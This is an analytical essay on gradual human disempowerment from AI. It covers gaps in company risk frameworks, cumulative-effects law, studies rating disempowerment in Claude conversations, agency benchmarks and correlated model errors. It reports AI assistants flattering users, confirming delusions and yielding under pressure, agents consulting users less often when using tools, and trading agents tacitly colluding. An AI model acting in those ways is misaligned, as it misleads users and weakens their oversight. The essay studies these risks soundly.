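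The companies' frameworks mainly address catastrophes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated its Astra model at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The rating depends on what the model can do, not on how many organisations use it.

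According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability matters under OpenAI's framework only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Gradual disempowerment might not meet several of these criteria. People disagree about how plausible it is, and there is no agreed measure of collective influence. It might not count as severe, because people who grow richer while losing influence suffer neither mass injury nor economic damage. A gradual loss of influence that ended after forty years would fail the last criterion, since it would be neither immediate nor irreversible. It's also hard to identify which capability to assess, because ordinary competence at office work might be enough to cause disempowerment.

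OpenAI does address parts of the problem elsewhere. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns persuasion to other policies, including limits on using OpenAI's tools for political campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI's (2026) policy agenda covers workforce and economic transition. Neither subject has a capability threshold that would trigger safeguards before release.

This may change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the rules. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, attributes the company's heightened concern to a security incident and to early signs of Astra's hacking ability. An assessor can find both kinds of problem by studying one model.

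Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer to considering a whole system. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest in early December. It sets thresholds for help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems that could do lasting damage through sabotage, and automated research. The sabotage threshold depends partly on how heavily people rely on the systems, and Anthropic expects that it may eventually apply to AI in government. A measure of disempowerment would need to track reliance, among other things, but this policy would not flag a system that people rely on heavily if it never sabotages anything.

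GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. That commitment applied whatever competitors did. Since February 2026, the company has argued that what matters to society is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", and that the world might end up less safe if one careful developer stops while careless ones continue.

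This is macroprudential in one respect, because Anthropic now considers how developers affect one another. But the "ecosystem" consists mainly of other companies with advanced models, and the risk being considered is still catastrophe. The policy also allows Anthropic to justify a decision partly by its marginal risk, meaning the risk its own systems add to what other developers' systems would pose anyway.

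Marginal reasoning works badly for cumulative effects. Suppose ten developers each supply systems that do a tenth of a country's clerical work. Each can correctly say that its marginal contribution is close to zero, because the other nine would take over its customers if it withdrew. But the country's clerks have still lost their jobs. During a boom, Borio's bank manager is in much the same position as each of these developers.

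Anthropic places some limits on its use of this argument. When it relies on marginal risk because the industry-wide risk is high, it must compare its safeguards with competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and an independent trust must approve the report. The company also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. These requirements could work well for cumulative automation too, but they apply only to catastrophic risks. OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

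Anthropic leaves wider social effects to its usage policy and research. Its 2026 *Public Benefit Report* assesses the company's progress on strengthening democracy and sharing AI's benefits, and the company plans to repeat the assessment every year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans a policy on how fast AI development should go. Pace affects all of society at once, so this policy would be a departure from judging single models. But the speed of research is different from the amount of work and authority that people hand over to AI.

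Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follows a similar pattern. Its third version, from September 2025, added a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. This threshold is relevant to politics and culture, but people can also lose influence over culture without any model manipulating them, because nobody needs their reporting or art any more.

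These omissions matter beyond the companies because, according to GovAI, frameworks of this kind have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The laws now influence the companies too. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

### Would the broadest clauses register a slow loss?

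NIST has probably described the gap most directly. Its January 2023 AI Risk Management Framework lists harm to democratic participation and to connected systems such as global finance. In a 2024 supplement on generative AI, NIST writes that risks can exist "beyond a single system or organizational context". Its examples include many organisations relying on the same model, and effects on labour markets.

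NIST's guidance lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, which is a weakness when the risk comes from many organisations' combined use of AI. A hospital that follows the guidance can test its own scheduling system, but it can't tell how such systems together affect the national labour market. Even if it concluded that the combined effect was bad, giving up its own system would change almost nothing.

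Better methods for assessing single systems would help only partly. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) say that current assessments test selectively and often make no serious attempt to trace how AI could harm society. They adapt a method from nuclear power and aerospace, in which assessors follow chains of causes from a system's features to its effects on society and estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands. The resulting report card aggregates the risk estimates for one AI system, so someone would still have to combine the report cards of different systems. Adding them up wouldn't be enough, because the fourth automated office in the invented city does more damage than the first.

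Assessments can also miss slow changes. Suppose a measure of residents' influence falls by 2% a year and an assessor treats any change below 5% as insignificant. If she compares each year only with the year before, she will never report a problem, although a third of the influence will be gone after twenty years. Large platforms have to repeat their DSA assessments at least annually, which would help if they compared each result with a fixed starting point, but the DSA doesn't set one.

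### Counting projects together in environmental law

Environmental regulators have long had to deal with harms that build up from many small decisions. Two hundred wells can dry up a river even though each may barely lower the water table. US regulations from 1978 therefore required federal agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever carried them out. Under these regulations, cumulative impacts could come from "individually minor but collectively significant" actions. The EU's directive on environmental impact assessment imposes a similar but narrower duty, which covers other existing or approved projects.

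Under such a duty, the assessor of the police system in the invented city would also have to take into account the systems at the tax office, the bank and the newspaper, and under the American wording any others that were reasonably foreseeable. She might then reject the police system even though it was no worse than the other three. That seems unfair to whoever applies last, and it would give everyone a reason to apply early.

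Courts have sometimes enforced the duty to examine the combined effects of projects. In 2004 a US appeals court rejected separate assessments of timber sales in the same Oregon watershed because the government hadn't properly examined what the sales would do together. A rule that only required assessing each project on its own would have allowed this sort of error.

Cumulative effects assessment has generally been poor, however. Cooper and Sheate (2002) found that about half of fifty British environmental statements mentioned cumulative effects, and far fewer discussed them. Duinker and Greig (2006), in *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada*, concluded that Canadian practice at the time might be doing more harm than good. Among other things, they blamed assessing cumulative effects within single projects, focusing on getting projects approved, and not knowing how much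 damage an ecosystem can take. A developer who wants a permit has little reason to study other people's projects, and often lacks the data to do so.

The duty has also been vulnerable to political change. The US government deleted the definition of cumulative impacts in 2020, restored it in 2022 and withdrew the regulations altogether in 2025. That year the Supreme Court ruled that an agency assessing a Utah railway for crude oil didn't have to consider the effects of separate drilling and refining projects, even if the railway would encourage those projects.

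US water law offers an alternative. For polluted waters, states calculate the largest amount of a pollutant that the water can take and still meet its quality standard, then divide that amount among the sources. This is similar to Borio's top-down method for bank capital. The water approach requires measuring the pollutant, agreeing on a limit and tracing the sources, and nobody can yet do any of these for people's collective influence.

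## What can be learned from rating individual conversations with AI?

Ratings of individual conversations can show how often an AI assistant risks misleading the person using it, or making decisions that the person would rather make herself. But they can't show whether people as a group are losing influence, largely because the people who lose it may never appear in those conversations.

The largest study of this kind is Sharma and colleagues' analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which Anthropic summarized for general readers in *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026). Two of the four researchers, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment.

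### How the researchers rated private conversations

To protect users' privacy, Sharma and colleagues had AI models read the conversations. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233, about 7% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each one and described what happened in it. Software grouped similar descriptions, and the researchers read summaries of the groups.

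Opus looked for three kinds of distortion. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant would distort her view of reality if it convinced her that the forest is only scrubland. It would distort her value judgment if it pressured her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife. It would distort her action if it drafted a public comment that she submitted even though it didn't express her position.

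A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. They also rated four "amplifying factors", which aren't disempowering in themselves but might make distortion more likely. Each rating was none, mild, moderate or severe. The table gives Anthropic's reported rates of severe ratings.

| What Opus rated | What "severe" means | Share of conversations |
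|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis or may be in danger | 1 in 300 |
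| Attachment | The user's sense of identity depends on the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user can't function without the AI | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user treats the AI as a master or a god | 1 in 3,900 |

To validate the ratings, Sharma and colleagues compared Opus with a human rater on all seven scales for 50 conversations. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that wasn't severe. In a separate check, the small screening model wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

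Severe cases are so rare that small errors can greatly change their measured rate. Opus rated about 1,140 conversations, or 0.076%, as having severe reality distortion potential. If it wrongly gave that rating to one in 150 of the conversations that passed the screen, those mistakes would account for about 735 of the 1,140. A test on 50 conversations is too small to rule out that error rate. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise, and it seems safest to read them as orders of magnitude.

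### What the ratings showed

Most conversations raised no concern. Where Claude might have distorted a user's view of reality, it usually did so by agreeing too readily with what they already believed, and seldom by inventing facts. Users often asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, with questions like "am I wrong?", and rarely pushed back on the answers.

Opus also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted. It found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice has little reason to return and say so.

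About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% of those about health and about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development.

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate and severe ratings became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain this, because the rates also rose within those topics. But the trend is weak evidence about ordinary use, because as models improve, users may send in fewer complaints about simple failures, which would make every other kind of conversation a larger share of the feedback.

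Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential. Approval fell below average when there were signs that a user's actions or value judgments had actually been distorted, but users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favorably. A company that relied on complaints would therefore miss many of the worst cases.

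Training on users' approval could make the problem worse, so the researchers tested a preference model, which companies use in training to predict which answers people will like. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 test conversations, kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering answers, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Picking the answers the preference model scored highest didn't much change how often answers were disempowering. This is better than users' approval alone would suggest, but it also means this kind of training wouldn't reliably fix the problem.

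### What multiplying by volume adds

Sharma and colleagues estimate that even low rates could affect many conversations. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 of them (0.076%) would have severe reality distortion potential, and more than 300,000 (one in 300) would involve severe user vulnerability.

A company planning support for people in crisis needs these totals, because a rate that sounds negligible can still mean that many people are suffering. If each case harms only the person concerned, adding up the cases is also a reasonable way to estimate the total harm.

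The calculation applies a rate from Claude to a hypothetical chatbot that might behave differently and attract different users. Also, 76,000 conversations could involve far fewer than 76,000 people, since someone experiencing a delusion may start several conversations a day.

More basically, the total leaves out how the cases relate to one another. Suppose 76,000 voters each let an assistant choose their candidate in a two-way race. If the assistant is equally likely to pick either candidate each time, most of the choices cancel out, and the winner's margin among these voters is typically a few hundred votes (the square root of 76,000 is about 276). If it always picks the same candidate, the margin is 76,000. Each conversation could get the same rating either way. The supervisor of the two banks with matching or opposite tilts had the same problem.

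Researchers could partly fix this by recording which way each conversation pushes the user and checking whether the directions match. But multiplying the ratings can't account for an effect they don't cover.

### The people outside the conversation

About 40% of the conversations in the sample were about software development, the clearest test case, and almost none of those had moderate or severe distortion potential. Anthropic also reported rates of around 1% or less for education and career (38% of conversations) and for business and finance (26%). The shares overlap because a conversation can cover several topics.

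These low ratings are correct by the researchers' definition. A programmer who asks for working code and gets it hasn't been misled about anything. But suppose Claude helps her do the work of three people, and her employer lays off two colleagues. Those colleagues, who took no part in the conversation, lose their income and whatever influence they had because the company needed them.

This is an inference, because Sharma and colleagues didn't measure employment. Cheaper software might also increase demand for programmers. Employment figures are the place to check, since the ratings would be equally low either way. The ratings could even mislead someone who used them to decide where to look for aggregate disempowerment, because they are lowest in several areas where people do paid work. The sample also covers only consumer conversations, so it would miss a company's system that processes invoices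 without anyone chatting to it.

Opus also had no way to rate the effect on people who read what Claude wrote. In one group of about 50 conversations, users had Claude write complete news articles, mostly on military and political subjects, and asked for text that would get past AI detectors. Opus gave these conversations a moderate rating because the users had handed over so much of the writing.

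The definition also leaves out most loss of skill. In the researchers' view, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS isn't disempowered, because she can still see the world accurately and act on her values. That seems right for one traveller but less clear for a whole profession, because workers who can no longer do a job without AI may find it harder to bargain with its supplier.

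### How individual distortion could become collective

Sharma and colleagues do suggest how the individual problem could become a collective one. They argue that before AI systems replace workers outright, workers will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If the people in those teams let the AI shape their judgments, their work could systematically depart from the values people would express on their own. Such teams would still win business if they were faster or cheaper, and more of the economy and culture would come to reflect values that nobody chose. In the invented city, the newspaper's editor could remain formally in charge while gradually adopting the language model's ranking of stories by importance.

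The mechanism is plausible, but the study offers little evidence that it is operating. For it to operate, distortion would have to be common in economically or culturally important work and lean in a consistent direction. The study found low rates for most work topics and did not measure direction. The 5% rate for society and culture is perhaps a better reason for concern, though many of those conversations may not have involved producing culture.

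The researchers also accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. Low ratings for situational disempowerment in individual conversations are therefore only weak evidence against the collective hypothesis.

### Newer studies of users' agency

Some later studies address the limits of single transcripts. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 140,000 prompts that 52 people donated from their chat histories. It looked for prompts that treat the AI as an oracle by asking it for a judgment or decision on a personal question, rather than for information or perspectives. Over time, these prompts became a larger share of participants' subjective personal questions. Participants also underestimated how often they wrote them, which suggests that surveys would miss some of this behaviour. However, 52 volunteers are too few to represent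 the public.

Cheng and colleagues also raise the concern that if many people take similar questions to the same few systems, their decisions may become more alike and the providers may gain influence over users' values. This would be the kind of common exposure that worried Borio, but the study didn't measure it.

Flattery seems to be part of the problem. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that about 6% of a million conversations were requests for guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

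A randomised experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. It concluded that the sycophantic AI made dealing with other people less appealing over time. If that holds widely, it could matter for collective influence, since people who avoid one another are harder to organise, though this link is speculative.

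Benchmarks test the assistants directly. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models 500 tests on each of six behaviours that might support users' agency. Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for respecting users' unusual values. Newer models weren't always better. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on declining to act as a user's partner or close companion, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. People also disagree about what supports agency. The 468 human raters agreed with one another less than the AI judge agreed with their average.

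In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten more recent models in 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six turns. The models showed the desired behaviour in 69% of the tests for desired behaviours and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53% of the tests for harmful ones. They did worst on learning and skills, where the figures were 46% and 16%. The benchmark treats it as a harm when a model does a student's work without teaching her anything, so it covers some of the deskilling that the Claude study leaves out.

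These failure rates are far higher than those in the Claude study, but they measure how easily a model gives way under pressure, whereas Sharma and colleagues estimated how often problems arise in ordinary use. The benchmark's simulated users had instructions to persist when a model resisted, and reviewers judged the pressure significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they checked.

Both kinds of study assume that a person is taking part in the conversation, which becomes less true as AI agents do more work on their own. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 scenarios in which an agent could act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out a task with tools than when only judging a proposed action. Asking the same question in a different way also changed how often a model acted,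 by up to 52.5 percentage points. A developer that relied on the judgment test would overestimate how often its agents consult people. The agents' transcripts would also contain fewer human decisions to rate.

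## How could many acceptable uses of AI add up to disempowerment?

Many uses of AI could each pass a risk assessment and still add up to disempowerment. This could happen if each use removes one reason for institutions to take notice of people, and each assessor assumes that the other reasons will last. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this might happen.

### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues start from present-day institutions and reason towards a catastrophe:

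1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them in two ways. They steer deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also have to take account of people because they need human labour and thought.
3. If AI takes over the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
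4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Economies, states and cultures affect one another, so drift in one can cause drift in the others.
6. If they all drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps not even enough to survive.

The second kind of influence in step 2 is easy to overlook because no society has ever gone without it. A ministry that needs thousands of officials has to give orders that thousands of people are willing to carry out, whether or not anyone votes on them. Step 3 is hard to test because researchers can't observe a modern economy that has no use for most of its people. They have to rely on partial comparisons instead.

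Step 6 is the largest claim, because a country could go through the first five steps and then settle at a lower but stable level of human influence.

### What institutions need people for

People have economic influence mainly because they work and spend. An employer who ignores his staff risks losing them. Earlier machines replaced workers mostly in particular tasks, leaving other work that only people could do. AI could learn that work too, perhaps faster than people can retrain. As wages shrink, households spend less, and companies have less reason to produce what households want. Some people would still have influence as owners of shares or land, but those who live on their wages would have little to bargain with.

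Governments depend on people's work because they tax it. Political scientists have studied rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or other resources and so have less need to tax the public. Many of these governments are unresponsive to their citizens and use the money to buy off or suppress opposition. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state funded by taxes on AI companies would have similar incentives.

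The comparison has limits. Political scientists disagree about how much oil itself is to blame, and Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one. So democratic institutions can survive a windfall, at least where they were already strong. But Norway still needed its workers, officials and soldiers after it found oil, and AI might replace many people in each group.

In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud calls liberal democracy a historical "aberration". He thinks it emerged because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. If he's right, AI could end the conditions that made democracy worthwhile for states. But people also fought for the vote on moral grounds, and rights can outlast the conditions that produced them.

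Rulers also need people to carry out their threats. In August 1991, elite Soviet troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup they were supposed to support collapsed within days. Automated police and military systems could remove this check. Someone assessing such a system in isolation will probably count its reliable obedience as a virtue, and for most orders it is. Developers could build systems that refuse unlawful orders, but someone would have to decide which orders are unlawful.

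Culture is harder to analyse because nobody runs it. Stories, customs and political ideas spread when people repeat them, so people have some say in which ones survive. If AI systems write much of what people read, and increasingly write for one another, ideas could spread for reasons that have little to do with what people like or need. Duvenaud warns that this machine-to-machine culture could drift in ways that harm people. This is probably the most speculative of the mechanisms, and it's unclear how anyone would tell harmful drift from ordinary cultural change.

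People who dislike these changes may find it hard to opt out. A company that keeps its human staff while its rivals automate may have higher costs and lose customers, and a country that does the same may fall behind militarily. Those who opt out end up with fewer resources, so their choices matter less to what happens next. Duvenaud argues that giving everyone a perfectly loyal AI wouldn't solve this. A loyal assistant might correctly advise the owner of a small accounting firm to replace her staff, even if she would prefer a world in which no accounting firm did so.

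The government could make up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. This could keep people out of poverty, but they would come to depend on the government at a time when it needed them less. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one system to correct another can shift the burden instead of removing it.

Separate assessments could hide this problem. Someone who assesses job losses might write that an elected government can redistribute the gains. Someone who assesses automation in government might write that citizens' economic power will keep officials honest. Each relies on a safeguard that the other has reason to think is weakening.

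### Small harms and a trigger

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another way small effects could accumulate. Under its "accumulative" hypothesis, moderate disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society can't recover. The paper contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt catastrophe.

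The paper's main scenario takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made sensible public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. Hackers can get in through household devices. Civilisation has survived all this. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable markets, riots break out, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response.

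Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both imply that assessing one kind of harm at a time will miss something important. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, power grids, markets and governments stop working, while Kulveit et al. describe a future in which they might work better than ever without serving most people. A government that invested in backup power and secure networks would make the first outcome less likely but do little about the second.

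Existing ratings might identify the trigger in the 2040 scenario, since OpenAI already assesses whether its models can break into well-protected systems. The ratings would be less likely to show how fragile everything else had become.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without permanently ruining humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and that Covid-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. The pandemic is good evidence that damage can spread fast, but not that it would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years.

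Another objection is that nobody could keep track of so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is realistic and proposes that separate bodies monitor different sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators do for systemic risk. That seems sensible, but the hypothesis will be hard to test until someone builds such a network.

### Why the total can differ from the sum

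Adding up separate risk ratings gives the right total only if the effect of each use of AI doesn't depend on the other uses. It can depend on them if effects change once total use passes a threshold, if organisations react to one another or rely on the same AI models, or if different uses remove one another's substitutes.

An imaginary small port can illustrate thresholds. It has ten cranes and needs five working to stay open, so its crane drivers can close it by striking. The port automates one crane a year. For the first four years, a strike would still close the port, and each year's assessor can truthfully report that the drivers have kept that power. Once the fifth crane is automated, the port can stay open through a strike. The fifth assessor might blame the fifth crane, although the other four contributed just as much.

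One organisation's decision to automate can push others to follow. Suppose ten companies automate for reasons of their own, and every two companies that automate push one more to do the same. The first ten lead to five more, those five lead to two or three more, and the total approaches 20. Assessing the original ten separately would miss half of the effect. If every ten companies pushed nine more to automate, the total would approach 100.

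*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) derives a similar multiplier for AI agents that respond to one another. Harm in the model becomes "a fixed point rather than a sum", meaning a level consistent with everyone's reactions to it. The multiplier grows as agents defer more to their peers, and the model has a threshold for contagion that depends on how the agents are connected. Both economists work in the Federal Reserve system but wrote the paper in a personal capacity, and they describe their numbers as illustrative.

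Interacting AI systems can also produce outcomes that nobody designed. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI agents that trade electricity move in herds or tacitly collude. In another, agents in a welfare system produce an implicit form of social scoring. Regulators might struggle to apply the EU AI Act's ban on social scoring if no single system does the scoring. Both scenarios are hypothetical, so they show what assessors could miss but not how often it happens.

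### Do different AI models fail together?

Banks that hold the same assets can fail together. Similarly, organisations that use AI can all depend on one model, or on several models that make the same mistakes. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, rank the features of AI that could worsen systemic risk in finance. They put the difficulty of monitoring AI first, concentration among a few providers second and the uniformity of models third. Their report, for a scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, adds that current AI rules focus on protecting individuals and may not do enough about systemic risk.

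In Nagaraj and Lee's model, adding more agents cannot reduce the risk from a shared AI model below a certain level. Yet each organisation can have good reasons to use the shared model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

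Common exposure can weaken people's influence, which often depends on being able to go elsewhere. An applicant turned down by one bank can try another, and a journalist can take a rejected story to a competitor. If the banks or newspapers all use models with the same blind spots, these alternatives may not help much.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

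Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewing the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently. If all the employers had used the same model to fill the same job, the figure would have been 75%, because they would all have interviewed the same people.

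Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, and some applicants and employers benefited. In a version where employers competed to fill vacancies, applicants who found jobs were more likely to get one they wanted when employers used the same model, because the same people received several offers. The most recent models also gave employers the best results, although their errors were more correlated than those of a random selection of models.

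Asking several models doesn't necessarily give a more accurate answer than asking one. On questions about Colombian law, models that got an answer wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14% of them.

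Comparing models in pairs can understate how often they all fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, about 2.5 times as many as expected from the correlations between pairs. Chen likens this to a known weakness in the financial models that investors used to price portfolios of loans. However, 17 is a small number, and any errors in the answer key would make every model look wrong.

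Other evidence is mixed. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), one group of leading models deviated in very similar ways across 62 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common.

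A similar problem affects much of this research, since models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from the two leaderboards used by Kim and colleagues, who included Garg. Once they allowed for each question's difficulty, the excess agreement between models shrank a great deal, and for some pairs became slightly negative.

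But Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, and if every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will just look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the method found almost no similarity between them. The similarity appeared only after they added other companies' models. On the leaderboard with the more varied models, they concluded that some real similarity remained and that it seemed to depend on who had built the models.

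The cause of shared failures may hardly matter to someone who needs a loan. If every bank's model fails on difficult cases, an applicant with a difficult case can't get a better decision by trying another bank, even if the models differ in other ways. The cause matters more to a regulator, because requiring banks to use different suppliers helps only if the suppliers' models fail on different people. It would also help to know how the models compare with the staff they replace, since loan officers and recruiters can share prejudices too.

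### Five channels of influence

Separate ratings can also mislead when organisations use entirely different models. Suppose people can try to stop a harmful policy in five ways: voting, withholding taxes, striking, boycotting companies and refusing to carry out orders. Each has an independent 50% chance of success, and one success is enough. People fail only if all five fail, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%.

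If automation cuts one channel's chance of success to 0.1, the probability that people fail rises to 0.5⁴ × 0.9, or 5.6%, so they prevail 94.4% of the time. The cut lowers their chance of prevailing by 2.5 percentage points, which an assessor might well accept. Five assessors who each look at a different channel, and assume the other four are unchanged, would report losses that sum to 12.5 points. But if all five cuts happen, people fail with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59.0%, and prevail only 41.0% of the time. The combined loss is 55.9 points, more than four times the sum of the reported losses.

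If the cuts happen one after another, the first removes 2.5 points and the rest remove 4.5, 8.1, 14.6 and 26.2, because each channel matters more when the others are weak. These losses do sum to 55.9, so assessors who took account of earlier cuts would get the total right. An assessor who objected to any loss above five points would object to the third cut.

If all five channels must succeed for people to prevail, adding up the separate ratings overstates the loss instead of understating it. People then prevail only 3.1% of the time before any cuts. Cutting one channel lowers this to 0.6%, again a loss of 2.5 points, so five separate ratings again sum to 12.5 points. But cutting all five lowers the chance by only 3.1 points, which is nearly all of what it was at the start.

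There are also cases in between, where people need some of the channels to succeed but not all of them.

| Successes needed | People prevail before any cuts | People prevail after all five cuts | Sum of separate ratings | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.9% | 41.0% | 12.5 points | 55.9 points |
| 2 | 81.3% | 8.1% | 50 points | 73.1 points |
| 3 | 50.0% | 0.9% | 75 points | 49.1 points |
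| 4 | 18.8% | 0.05% | 50 points | 18.7 points |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.001% | 12.5 points | 3.1 points |

With these numbers, separate ratings understate the loss if people need one or two successes and overstate it if they need three or more. Whether the ratings are too low or too high depends on how easily the channels can substitute for one another. So even if AI weakens many channels, the ratings are not necessarily too optimistic.

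The result also depends on the channels being independent. Suppose one success is enough, but all five channels come to rely on the same AI system, so that they succeed or fail together. People would then prevail 50% of the time instead of 96.9%. Rating each channel separately would show no loss, because each would still have a 50% chance of success.

### Which case do real institutions resemble?

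People who want to stop something often need only one success, or close to it. A political prosecution can fail because a detective, a prosecutor, a judge or a jury won't go along with it. Constitutions often create several such checks on purpose. The invented mayor's plan could have been blocked in the same way until all four offices had automated.

Getting something done, by contrast, usually requires nearly every part of a process to work. A new law may need a majority in parliament, money to pay for it, officials to carry it out and courts that let it stand. If any one of these is missing, the law's supporters achieve little. So if separate ratings understate the effect of cumulative automation, the damage they miss is probably greatest to people's ability to say no.

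Real channels don't fit neatly into either case, because they also support one another. Winning an election achieves little if soldiers will help the loser stay in office. Soldiers' ability to refuse orders is therefore a channel of its own and also protects the vote. If assessors rated automated soldiers only on the loss of that ability, they would miss much of the damage.

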